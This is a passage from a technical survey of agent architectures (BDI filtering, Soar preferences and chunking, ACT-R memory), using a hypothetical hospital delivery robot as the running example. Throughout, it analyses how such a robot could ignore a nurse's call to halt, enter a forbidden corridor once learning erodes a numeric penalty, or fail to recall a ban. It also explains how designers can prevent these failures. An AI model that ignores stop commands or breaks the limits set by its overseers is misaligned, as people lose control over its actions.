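Pollack then repeated the comparison with the original kind of filter in a richer Tileworld. Agents had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more for tiles that matched a hole's shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

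The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The gap was modest, and it was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options arise and there is time to consider them, so filtering helps little. As the world speeds up, deliberating does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity, because the agent completes a smaller share of the available tasks. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

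Pollack presents her results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, but they found an advantage for caution in very fast-changing worlds and she found none. Her agents filtered options by content, whereas theirs reconsidered on a schedule. Neither study supports a universal best amount of reconsideration. The best amount depends on how fast the world changes, how long deliberation takes, and whether the agent can tell which changes matter.

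Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later built agents that decided when to reconsider a plan by estimating whether deliberation was worth the time. These agents reconsidered more often in environments that changed faster, without a designer setting the rate.

The case for a filter is weaker when deliberation uses almost no resources. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives from a mathematical model that when replanning uses no resources, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. These may include overseers who have approved the plan. Someone who has checked a robot's route has good reason to want the robot to follow it, so a bold agent can be easier to supervise, though this may not hold once the overseer needs it to stop.

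### How an override could pick the right options

Bratman and colleagues did not specify the contents of the override. Cariani argues that each later attempt to do so is either too narrow or requires too much computation.

Pollack and Ringuette's override compares points, which ties it too closely to one task. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 97 and is walking to a distant 10-point hole when a 3-point hole opens beside it. Filling the new hole would finish the job, but the override does not trigger because that hole is worth fewer points. Kinny and Georgeff's timer responds only to the passage of time, but the decision to reconsider should depend on how the world or the agent's desires have changed.

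One could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall. This handles the 3-point hole, but most of deliberation is working out overall desirability, so the override would take nearly as much work as the deliberation it is meant to avoid.

Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons treated the choice of whether to reconsider as reasoning about reasoning. In one of their models, the agent divides its average distance from squares on the board by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than its distance to the hole it is heading for, it keeps its plan. With an average distance of 10 and a target 6 squares away, the agent keeps its plan after one new hole, when the result is 10, but reconsiders after two, when it is 5. Cariani objects that this calculation leaves out how valuable and how close the new holes are. He also considers it a rule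 of thumb about the surroundings rather than real reasoning about reasoning.

His own proposal is to compare options on the separate factors that make them desirable, such as points and distance, using only those the agent can know with little or no effort. The override fires if the new option beats the current one on at least one factor by more than that factor's threshold. The 3-point hole could therefore qualify on distance alone. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case where points are the only factor.

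This takes little computation and applies to many tasks, but Cariani has not tested it in simulation and calls for such tests. The thresholds also keep the agent from considering an option that is somewhat better on every factor but passes no single threshold, even if the agent would easily choose that option after deliberating.

Cariani restricts the override to comparing a new option with the plan's existing answer to the same question, such as "which hole should I fill?" If the plan has no answer to that question, the option stays filtered out until the question comes up during ordinary planning.

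### The delivery robot, bold and cautious

Nobody in Tileworld tells the agent to stop, so what follows for the delivery robot is again an inference.

The robot's filter can block or pass the same request depending on how much slack the plan has. If the parcel is due in an hour, "wait here a minute" is compatible with delivering it on time, so the request goes to deliberation. If the parcel is due in two minutes, the request conflicts with the plan and can reach deliberation only through the override.

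Suppose that in one shift 40 options conflict with the robot's plans, and that deliberating about each takes half a minute. Two are shortcuts that would save 5 minutes each, one is a nurse's call to halt, and the other 37 offer no benefit. The following comparison of four policies excludes any time the robot spends stopped after the nurse's call.

| Policy | Minutes deliberating | Minutes saved | Net gain | Does the robot consider the call? |
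|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsider for every option | 20 | 10 | −10 | Yes |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Reconsider if an option promises to save 4 minutes | 1 | 10 | 9 | No |
| The same, and also for any call to halt | 1.5 | 10 | 8.5 | Yes |

With the policy that delivers parcels best, the robot ignores the nurse's calls to halt. Its override works as intended, since halting saves no time. Making the override respond to these calls would add only half a minute of deliberation, but a designer who tunes it on delivery times alone would leave them out. The robot might do the same if it tuned its own override. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually do such tuning, raising the threshold when it notices too much fruitless deliberation.

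Cariani's override wouldn't automatically let the call to stop through either. If the plan has settled only which parcel to deliver next, "stop" doesn't answer that question and is still filtered out. If the plan has also settled whether to keep moving, the override lets the agent compare moving with stopping, but stopping scores worse on time and parcels delivered. The designers would have to add obedience to staff as a separate factor.

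Even a robot that considers the call may keep its plan, and at one metre per second it travels 30 metres during 30 seconds of deliberation.

Designers can avoid this weighing by building the response into the plan. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) describes a reasoning cycle in which a new belief can trigger a reaction attached to an intention. The reaction's steps then go ahead of the plan's remaining steps. One such reaction could be to stand still until a member of staff releases the robot. Designers would have to include it in every plan during which someone might need to stop the robot. The agent also handles one event per cycle, so a call could still wait behind other events.

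The robot is more likely to stay out of the forbidden corridor under a bold policy. If it adopts "keep out of that corridor" as an intention, the filter rejects any route through the corridor, and the robot never weighs the ban against a late parcel. But the corridor saves 8 minutes, so an override triggered by savings of 4 minutes or more would send that route to deliberation. The ban would then become a soft constraint, unless the designers exempt it from the override.

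## Soar: preferences, impasses and absolute prohibitions

A BDI agent can reconsider whether to enter the forbidden corridor if the short cut is attractive enough. Soar lets designers write the ban so that no advantage outweighs it. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures to which people add knowledge to build an agent. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) traces Soar to the early 1980s and lists agents that researchers have built with it for robots, computer games and large simulations.

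### The decision cycle

Soar stores an agent's skills as if-then rules. The rules respond to working memory, which holds what the agent currently perceives, its goals and its intermediate conclusions. An operator is a candidate action, such as driving into a corridor, asking a question or adding two numbers. Soar's manual divides each decision cycle into five phases.

1. Input: new sensor data enter working memory.

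2. Proposal: every rule whose conditions hold fires, in parallel with the others. Some rules draw conclusions about the situation, some propose operators, and some attach preferences to the proposed operators. This continues until nothing further changes.

3. Decision: a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator, or detects that it can't.

4. Application: rules carry out the selected operator by changing working memory or creating a motor command.

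5. Output: the commands go to the motors.

Soar therefore recalls knowledge in parallel but acts on it serially. ACT-R, the other widely used cognitive architecture, fires only one rule at a time and picks it by a learned estimate of its utility.

Soar has no attention filter like CogAff's. If a rule recognises a call to halt, it fires in the cycle in which the call enters working memory, however busy the robot is. The robot's response then depends on the kind of preference the rule creates.

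### Eight steps to one operator

The decision procedure considers the preferences in a fixed order and stops once it has a winner.

| Step | Preference | What Soar does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | Selects a required operator at once, if there is exactly one and no rule prohibits it |
| 2 | Acceptable | Collects the proposed operators as candidates |
| 3 | Prohibit | Removes prohibited candidates |
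| 4 | Reject | Removes rejected candidates |
| 5 | Better, worse | Removes any candidate that is worse than another |
| 6 | Best | Keeps only the "best" candidates, if there are any |
| 7 | Worst | Removes the "worst" candidates, unless all are "worst" |
| 8 | Indifferent | Chooses among the rest, often by number, if rules have marked them as interchangeable |

"Prohibit" is a hard constraint because Soar removes the operator before it compares candidates. A rule about late parcels that marks the corridor as "better" or "best" takes effect only at step 5 or 6, after Soar has removed the corridor.

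"Worse" is a soft constraint. If a rule marks the corridor as worse than the long way round, Soar won't choose the corridor while the long way is a candidate. But if a fire door closes and no rule proposes the long way any more, Soar chooses the corridor because it is the only candidate left. A low numeric value is softer still, since Soar adds it to the operator's other values.

"Reject" is weaker than "prohibit", although the two look similar. At step 1, Soar checks whether a required operator is also prohibited, but not whether it is also rejected. If Soar follows the documented order, a rule that requires the corridor would therefore override a rule that rejects it.

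If one rule requires an operator and another prohibits it, neither overrides the other, and Soar selects no operator. The manual calls this a constraint failure. It also occurs when rules require two different operators. Adding more preferences can't resolve the conflict, so the agent can proceed only when the situation changes enough for some of the conflicting preferences to disappear.

The ban on the corridor therefore holds even if another rule requires the corridor, though the robot may come to a standstill. For the same reason, "require" is a risky way to implement a stop command. If one rule requires "stop" and another requires "deliver the blood sample", Soar selects neither, and a motor command it has already sent may keep the robot moving. *What PREFERENCES are*, an older Penn State help page, advises against using "require" and "prohibit" in many cases.

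The manual defines a prohibited operator as one that the agent cannot select if it is to achieve its goal. That definition concerns the agent's own task, so using "prohibit" to enforce other people's rules is an inference from the mechanism. The software gives people two controls that bypass preferences. A user can interrupt the cycle from outside or, according to the documentation of Soar's *decide* command, force the selection of any proposed operator "regardless of preferences". Someone at the console could therefore send the robot into the corridor despite the prohibition.

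### Choosing by number

When several interchangeable candidates reach step 8, Soar can choose among them by their numeric preferences. Nason and Laird, in *Soar-RL*, give the Boltzmann formula for the probability of selecting operator *i*:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{S_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/T}}$$

Here *S* is the sum of an operator's numeric preferences and *T* is a setting called temperature. A high temperature makes the operators' chances of being selected more equal, and a low one favours the operator with the highest sum.

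With the delivery robot's earlier penalty of 40 points, and a short cut worth 16 points on time and 48 when 40 minutes late, the corridor's total is −24 or +8. The long way scores 0. The formula gives these chances of entering the corridor:

| | Temperature 25 | Temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 27.7% | 0.8% |
| 40 minutes late | 57.9% | 83.2% |

At Soar's default temperature of 25, a robot with time to spare enters the forbidden corridor on more than a quarter of its trips, although the penalty far exceeds the benefit. Lowering the temperature to 5 makes this rare, but the robot still has a 56% chance of entering at least once in 100 such trips. The lower temperature also makes a robot that is running late more likely to enter, because its choices follow the preference totals more closely and those totals then favor entering.

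The designer has to switch on Boltzmann selection. Soar's default policy picks operators in proportion to their values, which works badly with penalties. According to the *decide* documentation, the policy chooses uniformly at random if it encounters a value of zero or less. The source code in Soar's *exploration.h File Reference* (2012) instead skips such candidates and chooses uniformly only if no candidate has a positive value. On either account, the robot that is on time chooses between its two options with equal probability, since −24 and 0 are both non-positive, and raising the penalty to 400 would make no difference.

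Another policy, epsilon-greedy, by default takes the highest-scoring operator 90% of the time and picks one at random the other 10%. With two routes, the robot would enter the corridor on 5% of the trips when it is on time, again regardless of the size of the penalty.

### Impasses and interruption

Soar reaches an impasse when it can't select an operator or can't carry out the one it has selected. In a tie, the preferences don't separate the candidates, and in a conflict, they rank A above B and B above A. A constraint failure is also an impasse. In a no-change impasse, there is either no candidate or no rule that completes the selected operator.

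Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it. The agent can plan there, search its memory or ask someone for advice. The substate has its own operators and preferences and can read everything in the states above it. Laird notes, however, that perception and motor commands must go through the top state. A substate can run into an impasse of its own, so substates can form a stack. For example, no single rule carries out "deliver the parcel", so the robot works on it in a substate. If it then can't decide between two lifts, it compares them in a second substate below the first.

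In each phase Soar processes the states from the top down. If an event lets a higher state select a new operator, Soar removes the substates below it and ends the work in them. In the manual's example, an agent is deliberating about which of two blocks to move when a child throws one of them out of the window. The deliberation no longer matters, and Soar discards it.

When the agent reaches a lasting conclusion in a substate, Soar also records which facts from higher states the agent used. If one of those facts changes, Soar "interrupts the processing by removing the state" and restarts the deliberation. The manual describes an exploration robot that decides on a long journey partly because its power reserves are full. Without this tracking, the robot might carry on after its power had failed. The tracking covers only facts that the agent used. If the delivery robot planned its route without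 checking whether a corridor was open to it, news of a closure would not remove the plan in this way.

Suppose a nurse calls "halt" while the robot is choosing between lifts. A rule in the top state proposes "stop" and marks it as required. If nothing else is required, Soar replaces "deliver the parcel" with "stop" at the next decision and discards the deliberation about lifts. The robot doesn't first weigh the call against the delivery, as it might in CogAff or a BDI agent.

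The stop may not last, however, because Soar withdraws a preference as soon as the rule that created it no longer matches. If the rule matches only while the microphone picks up the word "halt", the requirement disappears when the sound fades, and the robot can select the delivery again. To prevent this, the designers need the "stop" operator to record the call in the top state, where it remains until staff release the robot.

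### Chunking: from deliberation to reflex

Soar can learn from an impasse by a process called chunking, which users have to switch on. When the agent produces a result in a substate, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts from higher states that those rules tested. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, a chunk, whose action is to produce the result. In a similar situation later, the chunk fires in the proposal phase, so the impasse doesn't arise. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, notes that chunking can compress hundreds of rule firings into one.

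A chunk can also skip a check that the agent would have made while deliberating. Suppose the robot plans routes in a substate, where a rule prohibits the corridor unless staff have given permission that day. On Monday they have given it, so the prohibition doesn't fire and the robot plans a route through the corridor. Soar builds the chunk from the rules that fired, so the chunk may amount to "for parcels to Ward 6, take the corridor", with no condition about permission. On Tuesday there is no permission, but the chunk fires immediately and the robot never enters the substate where the prohibition would have applied. If the designers had put the prohibition in the top state, it would have removed the corridor at step 3 even after the chunk was learned.

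The manual describes a related gap. By default, chunks leave out the preferences that guided the agent's choices in the substate, even those that affected the result. Designers can turn on a setting to include them, but the setting wouldn't help on Monday, when the prohibition created no preference to include.

A chunk can also remain after people withdraw the instruction it was learned from. The manual describes a technique for agents that learn from instruction, in which the new rule no longer depends on the instruction being in working memory. This saves people from repeating the instruction.

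Soar does not form chunks from choices that involved chance or numeric preferences, because the same deliberation might come out differently next time. A robot that uses numeric preferences in a substate to evaluate the corridor therefore doesn't learn a rule for making that choice without deliberation.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards it receives. In Soar, it changes only numeric preferences, and the tutorial describes it as off by default. Soar uses numeric preferences only if the other preferences leave more than one candidate, so no amount of reward can make a prohibited operator selectable. Laird considers this a safety advantage, because designers can write rules that always avoid collisions and leave the uncertain cases to learning.

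A numeric penalty has no such protection. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* chapter gives the standard update for an operator with total value *Q*:

$$\delta = \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q' - Q\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *Q′* is the value of the next operator, *α* is the learning rate (0.3 by default) and *γ* discounts future reward (0.9 by default). Soar divides the change *δ* equally among the learnable rules that contributed to the total.

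In Nason and Laird's example, an agent in a maze moves east towards a monster. One rule gives this move −5 because of the monster, and another gives it −0.82 because of the location. If the total change is −1, each value falls by 0.5, to −5.5 and −1.32, so the penalty grows.

For the delivery robot, learning can erode the penalty instead. Suppose one rule gives the corridor +16 for the time saved, another gives it −40 because entry is banned, and learning can change both values. The robot is on time, enters the corridor by chance, and receives a reward of 16 for the quick delivery. Nobody punishes it, and the next operator has a value of 0.

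| Trips through the corridor | Time saved | Ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | −40.0 | −24.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | −34.0 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 26.2 | −29.8 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 29.1 | −26.9 | 2.3 |

After three trips the corridor scores higher than the long way, even when the parcel is on time. The robot has learned correctly from its rewards, which didn't include the staff's objection. Designers could add a negative reward for entering, but the ban would then depend on the size of that reward and on the robot detecting every violation. Rewards also need not come from people, since Laird mentions an experimental version of Soar that generates them from the agent's own appraisals of events.

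### The corridor rule, written both ways

The next table compares the two versions of the ban. The prohibition is in the top state, and the penalty version uses Boltzmann selection at temperature 5.

| Situation | Prohibition | Penalty of 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| On time | Long way | Corridor on 0.8% of trips |
| 40 minutes late | Long way | Corridor on 83% of trips |
| Long way closed | Impasse | Corridor every time |
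| Another rule requires the corridor | Impasse | Corridor every time |
| On time, after the three rewarded trips | Does not arise | Corridor on 61% of trips |

If the long way is closed, the prohibition leads to an impasse, which gives the robot a chance to look for other options, such as waiting or asking staff. With the penalty, it drives straight into the corridor. The prohibition is clearly better if staff mean the ban to be absolute. If they would accept an exception for urgent blood, the designers have to write it into the prohibition's conditions.

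### A prohibition covers only what its rule matches

The prohibition might read: "If an operator moves the robot into a place marked as restricted, prohibit that operator." Soar always applies this rule when its conditions match working memory. But according to the manual, Soar has no built-in link between the symbols in working memory and real objects. If working memory does not mark the corridor as restricted, the robot can enter it without violating the rule as written.

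The prohibition could fail to apply in several ways. If the robot misjudges its position by a few metres, working memory may record it as being in the neighbouring corridor, which is unrestricted. The operator "follow the porter" doesn't name a destination, so the rule doesn't match even if the porter walks through the forbidden door. If the robot marks the corridor as restricted only while its camera sees the sign, a trolley parked in front of the sign removes both the marking and the prohibition.

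Designers can reduce these risks by storing the ban permanently in the top state and checking the robot's predicted path instead of the operator's stated destination. They still have to anticipate how the agent will represent each way of breaking the rule. A penalty also depends on matching, so this weakness is no reason to prefer a penalty to a ban.

### Soar with language models

Researchers have begun to connect Soar to large language models, mostly to supply knowledge that people used to write by hand. In the systems described here, Soar still selects the operator. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends films and local businesses, and queries a language model when Soar reaches an impasse. It then converts the answer into a new rule that proposes an operator. On one film dataset, the user's actual next film was among CogRec's top ten suggestions 31.2% of the time, compared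 with 29.0% when the same language model made the recommendations directly.

CogRec's new rules only propose operators, so a prohibition could still remove the operators they propose. But a rule can be much broader than the answer that produced it. In one example, the model recommended a film because the user liked cyberpunk, and the resulting rule proposes any item whose genre matches any of a user's preferences. CogRec consulted the model less often as it accumulated such rules, so a mistaken answer could influence many later choices without the model or a person reviewing it.

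*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar agent that uses a language model to translate people's words into symbols, and checks the model's answers against its own knowledge of the situation. If the model translated "the corridor by the pharmacy" as the wrong corridor and the check missed the error, Soar would reliably enforce the ban in the wrong corridor.

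In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language, with a success rate above 86%, and the system tests the rules by running them in Soar. Such a test can show that a prohibition blocks the door to the corridor, but it will reveal that the prohibition doesn't cover "follow the porter" only if the test includes a porter.

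## ACT-R: how interrupted goals fade and come back

ACT-R is a theory of human thought that also runs as a computer program. According to *ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019), it grew out of a 1973 memory simulation, and memory is still what it models best. Soar applies a prohibition whenever its rule matches the contents of working memory, but an ACT-R agent can know that a corridor is off limits and still drive in because it doesn't recall the prohibition in time.

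### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules that work in parallel. Separate modules process vision, control the hands, track the current goal and search long-term memory. Each module shares its results through a buffer that holds one unit of knowledge, such as "3 + 4 = 7". ACT-R's users call this unit a chunk, but in Soar the word means a learned rule.

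If-then rules called productions coordinate the modules. Productions can read only the buffers, so a fact in long-term memory affects behaviour only after a production has requested it and the memory module has placed it in a buffer. One production fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

Soar's working memory has no size limit, whereas ACT-R has only a few buffers. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, points out that this forces an ACT-R agent to keep much of its intermediate knowledge in long-term memory. A ban on using a corridor would probably be stored there too.

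### Choosing a production by its utility

When several productions match the buffers, ACT-R adds noise to their utilities and picks the highest. In the 2004 version, a production's utility was *PG − C*, where *P* is the estimated probability that it leads to the goal, *G* is the goal's value and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time. Later versions learn the utility *U* directly from rewards. *Introduction to ACT R* gives the update:

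$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(R - \Delta t - U)$$

Here *R* is the reward, *Δt* is the time between the production and the reward, and *α* is the learning rate.

Because delay lowers utility, this kind of learning can make an agent less likely to check its rules. Suppose that at the entrance to a corridor, one production drives the delivery robot straight in, while another first searches memory for a ban. A delivery earns a reward of 20, which arrives after 10 seconds if the robot drives straight in and after 11 if it checks first and finds nothing. With practice, the two utilities approach 10 and 9. ACT-R's choice formula has the same form as Soar's Boltzmann formula, and with the usual noise setting of 0.5, the robot would check on 12% of its approaches. If a check did turn up a ban, the detour would delay the reward further and lower the utility of checking even more.

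Laird also notes that an ACT-R agent can't read or directly set these utilities, or the activation values that govern its memory. It can influence them only indirectly, for example by rehearsing a fact. So when staff tell the robot that a rule is important, it can't directly raise the rule's utility or activation.

### What makes a memory available

A memory's activation determines whether the agent can retrieve it and how quickly:

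$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad B_i = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-d}$$

*B* is the base level, which reflects past use. Each use *k* adds an amount that shrinks with the time *t* since that use, at a decay rate *d* that is normally 0.5. Frequent and recent use therefore both raise activation. The middle term adds a boost from cues *j* in the agent's current focus. The cues share a total weight *W* of 1, and *S* is the strength of the link between a cue and the memory. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, explains that *S* approximates how much more likely the agent is to need the memory when the cue is present. Modellers often set *S* to about 2 minus the logarithm of the number of facts linked to the cue. The last term, *ε*, is noise.

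The agent can retrieve a memory only if its activation exceeds a threshold *τ*. The probability of this, and the time that retrieval takes, are:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-\tau)/s}} \qquad\qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

Here *A* excludes the momentary noise, whose size *s* is usually about 0.4. Anderson and colleagues relate the scaling factor *F* to the threshold *τ* by *F* = 0.35*e^τ*.

None of these equations has a term for importance. Activation estimates how likely the agent is to need a memory from its past use and present cues. This works well for everyday facts, but a ban that matters once a month has little past use to raise its activation.

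### A rarely used ban against a busy goal

Suppose the robot reaches a junction and searches its memory for what to do, and two memories match. It has used "deliver to Ward 6 by the shortest way" 4, 16, 25, 100 and 400 seconds ago, and "keep out of the pharmacy corridor" 100, 225 and 900 seconds ago. The threshold is −1. A sign at the junction is linked only to the ban, so it adds 2 to the ban's activation if the robot attends to nothing else.

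| Memory | Base level | Boost from the sign | Activation | Chance of passing the threshold | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 94% | 0.12 s |
| Ban, sign not seen | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 | 18% | 0.64 s |
| Ban, sign seen | −1.61 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 97% | 0.09 s |

ACT-R retrieves the more active memory, so the sign reverses the expected outcome. Noise makes the outcome less certain. If the noise affects the two memories independently, the ban is more active about 5% of the time without the sign and 62% with it. One more rehearsal of the ban, four seconds before the junction, would raise the 62% to 94%.

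The sign helps much less if it is generic. A notice linked to eight different facts would add nothing, since 2 minus the natural logarithm of 8 is slightly below zero. The sign also helps less if the robot looks at the parcel's label as well, because each cue then gets half the weight. If the label is linked only to the delivery, the ban's activation is −0.61 and the delivery's is 1.10.

### Memory for goals

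In many earlier theories, an agent stored unfinished goals in a stack. Each new goal went on top, and when the agent completed it, the one beneath was still intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, switched off ACT-R's goal stack and treated goals as ordinary memories, which decay and get confused with one another. In their model, the most active goal directs behaviour.

Three conditions govern whether a goal can take control. It has to exceed the interference level, which is the expected activation of its strongest rival among the old goals. A new goal gets there by strengthening, meaning that the agent retrieves it repeatedly, about once every 100 milliseconds, for a second or two. An old goal that newer ones have overtaken needs a cue to bring it back. Altmann and Trafton simplify the base level to

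$$m = \ln\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *n* is how many times the agent has retrieved the goal and *T* is the goal's age in seconds.

An agent can also strengthen a goal too much. Suppose the robot spends four seconds strengthening its delivery goal. A minute after it started doing so, a nurse tells it to wait, and it spends two seconds strengthening "wait". It has now retrieved the delivery goal 40 times and "wait" 20 times. "Wait" has an activation of 2.65 and the delivery goal 1.63, so the robot waits. If it retrieves neither goal again, their activations are equal 20 seconds after the nurse's instruction. After that the delivery goal is more active and, barring noise, the robot will drive off even though nobody has released it.

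Altmann and Trafton consider decay useful because it makes people reconsider what they are doing instead of persisting indefinitely. But decay is a fault when an instruction is meant to stay in force until someone lifts it. The designers would have to make the robot keep rehearsing "wait" or keep it in a buffer.

The model was tested on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it means setting many goals aside and returning to them. Fitted to the time people took over each move, the model accounted for 99% of the variance with four disks and 95% with five. With its memory for goals disabled, the five-disk figure fell to 52%. Without further adjustment, the intact model also predicted average solutions of 17.7 moves with four disks and 50.6 with five. People averaged 19.2 and 53.5, and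 the shortest solutions take 15 and 31.

A stack model fits the timings equally well but never makes a wrong move, so the errors are better evidence than the timings that goals are held in ordinary memory. The test is still modest, because it relies on only two averages from one puzzle.

The model also helps explain why people take their copies and leave the original in the photocopier. The main goal cues the steps that belong to it, and that cue disappears once the goal is complete. People therefore easily forget duties that come after the main task, such as locking the door after a delivery.

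### What brief interruptions do to people

If cues bring goals back, time to prepare before an interruption should help people resume. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, gave some participants an eight-second warning and interrupted others without warning. Those with a warning prepared more and resumed faster, although the others improved with practice. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving a related puzzle, the Tower of London. Participants took longer to resume their goal when it had been suspended for longer or when the interruption was more complex.

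An interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students cycle through seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At each step, the students answered a different question about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, they reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and for R, whether one was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a few characters before continuing.

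| | Four characters (200 students) | Two characters (100 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average interruption | 4.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Wrong step, straight after the interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step, on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |

After an interruption, students answered as accurately as before, but sometimes answered the wrong question. After the longer interruptions they took 3.04 seconds over the next step instead of 2.73, and after the shorter ones they didn't slow down measurably. An observer would therefore have had little sign that a student had lost their place.

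The shorter interruption lasted about as long as one ordinary step, so decay over time alone can't explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to the current step normally primes the next one, and that an interruption cuts off this priming.

The students received no orders to stop or change course. But if the account is right, an overseer who interrupts with a quick question may cause a person to skip a safety check. A reminder of the next step would reduce that risk.

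### Several goals without a central executive

People also pursue several goals at once, as when they walk and talk. *Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) proposes that each active goal produces its own thread of processing. Vision, the hands, memory and the production system can each serve only one thread at a time, but they can serve different threads simultaneously. The paper compares the production system to a cook with three orders. Fish can bake while pasta boils, but a cake that needs the oven must wait, and the cook can attend to only one dish at a time.

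No central executive ranks the goals. If two threads need the production system at once, the one that used it least recently goes first.

Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which two tasks barely interfered with each other after practice. People took 279 milliseconds to respond by hand to an object's position and 445 to respond aloud to a tone. When they did both together, the times were 283 and 456. According to ACT-R, this is because the tasks use different senses and different responses, and mostly need the production system at different moments.

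Salvucci and Taatgen argue that people can combine familiar tasks, such as washing dishes and mental arithmetic, the first time they try. A theory with an executive has to explain how the executive can already manage that particular pair.

Taking turns, however, ignores how much each task matters. Salvucci and Taatgen report that David Kieras and colleagues, using another architecture called EPIC, tried two general-purpose schemes, or executives, on a task that combined tracking with choices. Neither matched people's behaviour adequately, and an executive written for that task did better. People may therefore apply task-specific priorities, although the two general executives may just have been poor ones.

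Salvucci and Taatgen accept that people sometimes plan their multitasking deliberately. On his research page at the University of Groningen, Taatgen treats what prompts people to switch tasks, and whether they switch rationally, as a separate question. Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst (2009) combined threaded cognition with memory for goals to cover both rapid switching between tasks and long interruptions.

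Taking turns would help the delivery robot respond to a call to halt, because the driving thread couldn't monopolise the production system, however late the parcel was. But the halting thread would have no control over the driving thread, so the robot could brake and then set off again, as with CogAff's alarms, unless the designers added a production that suspends the delivery goal.

### A ban recalled too late

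ACT-R includes forgetting and noise because people forget things and their behavior varies. A robot's computer can store a ban indefinitely and look it up at every door, so the percentages above apply to a machine only if its designers give it a humanlike memory. The percentages also depend on the model's settings, even when they describe people. Anderson and colleagues report that the retrieval threshold has varied substantially between models, and *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) says that important parts of the theory differ from source to source without explanation.

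One problem does carry over to machines. If an agent consults only part of its memory at each step and selects that part by past use, it is less likely to retrieve rules for rare situations. Some software agents score their memories in a similar way, and language-model agents can lose a rule entirely when it drops out of the context window.

Suppose the designers do give the robot ACT-R's memory. In the morning, a nurse in the office tells it to keep out of the pharmacy corridor, and it stores the instruction. That afternoon it reaches the junction with a late parcel. The goal buffer holds the delivery and the visual buffer holds the junction, so the production "take the shortest way" matches and fires within 50 milliseconds. The ban isn't in any buffer, so it has no effect. A sign three metres inside the corridor may remind the robot of the ban, but by then the robot has already entered.

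Moving the sign to the junction may not be enough. In Altmann and Trafton's model, a cue works only if the agent has previously had it in focus together with the memory. The sign was not visible from the office, so the nurse would have done better to give the instruction at the door. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to prospective memory, which is remembering to act on an instruction when the occasion arises.

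Asking the robot about its rules wouldn't reveal the problem, because the question "may you use the pharmacy corridor?" is itself a cue. The robot could answer correctly and still drive into the corridor an hour later. Altmann and Trafton mention a human parallel in patients with frontal lobe damage, who can describe a task but fail to carry it out.

With practice, the robot can learn to obey the ban without recalling it. ACT-R can merge productions that fire in succession, along with the memory retrieved between them, into a single production. If the robot repeatedly recalls the ban at the junction and turns away, it can learn to turn away as soon as it sees the junction. But it must usually relearn the new production several times before that production can compete with the old ones, and a robot that seldom passes the junction may never relearn it often enough.

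The designers could require the robot to recall a permission, such as "this corridor is open to robots", before it enters a corridor. This is safer than requiring it only to search its memory and find no ban, because the search also finds nothing when there is a ban that the robot can't recall. If the robot can't recall a permission that it has, it stays out and takes a detour.

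## Appraisal models: evaluating events in order to set priorities

The ACT-R robot failed to recall its ban partly because nothing in ACT-R's memory equations represents how much a fact matters. Appraisal theories of emotion start from how much an event matters to an agent. They hold that the agent quickly evaluates the event against its goals, and that the pattern of these evaluations, called appraisals, determines which emotion follows. A sudden noise causes surprise because it is unexpected. If the person then finds that the source of the noise may injure them and that they can't prevent it, the surprise becomes fear.

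*Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, a textbook chapter, phrases the main variables as questions. How relevant is this event for me? What are its consequences? How well can I cope with them? The psychologist Klaus Scherer, whose theory the chapter follows, adds a fourth group of variables for how the event compares with the person's own standards and other people's. An external rule would most naturally enter the appraisal through this group.

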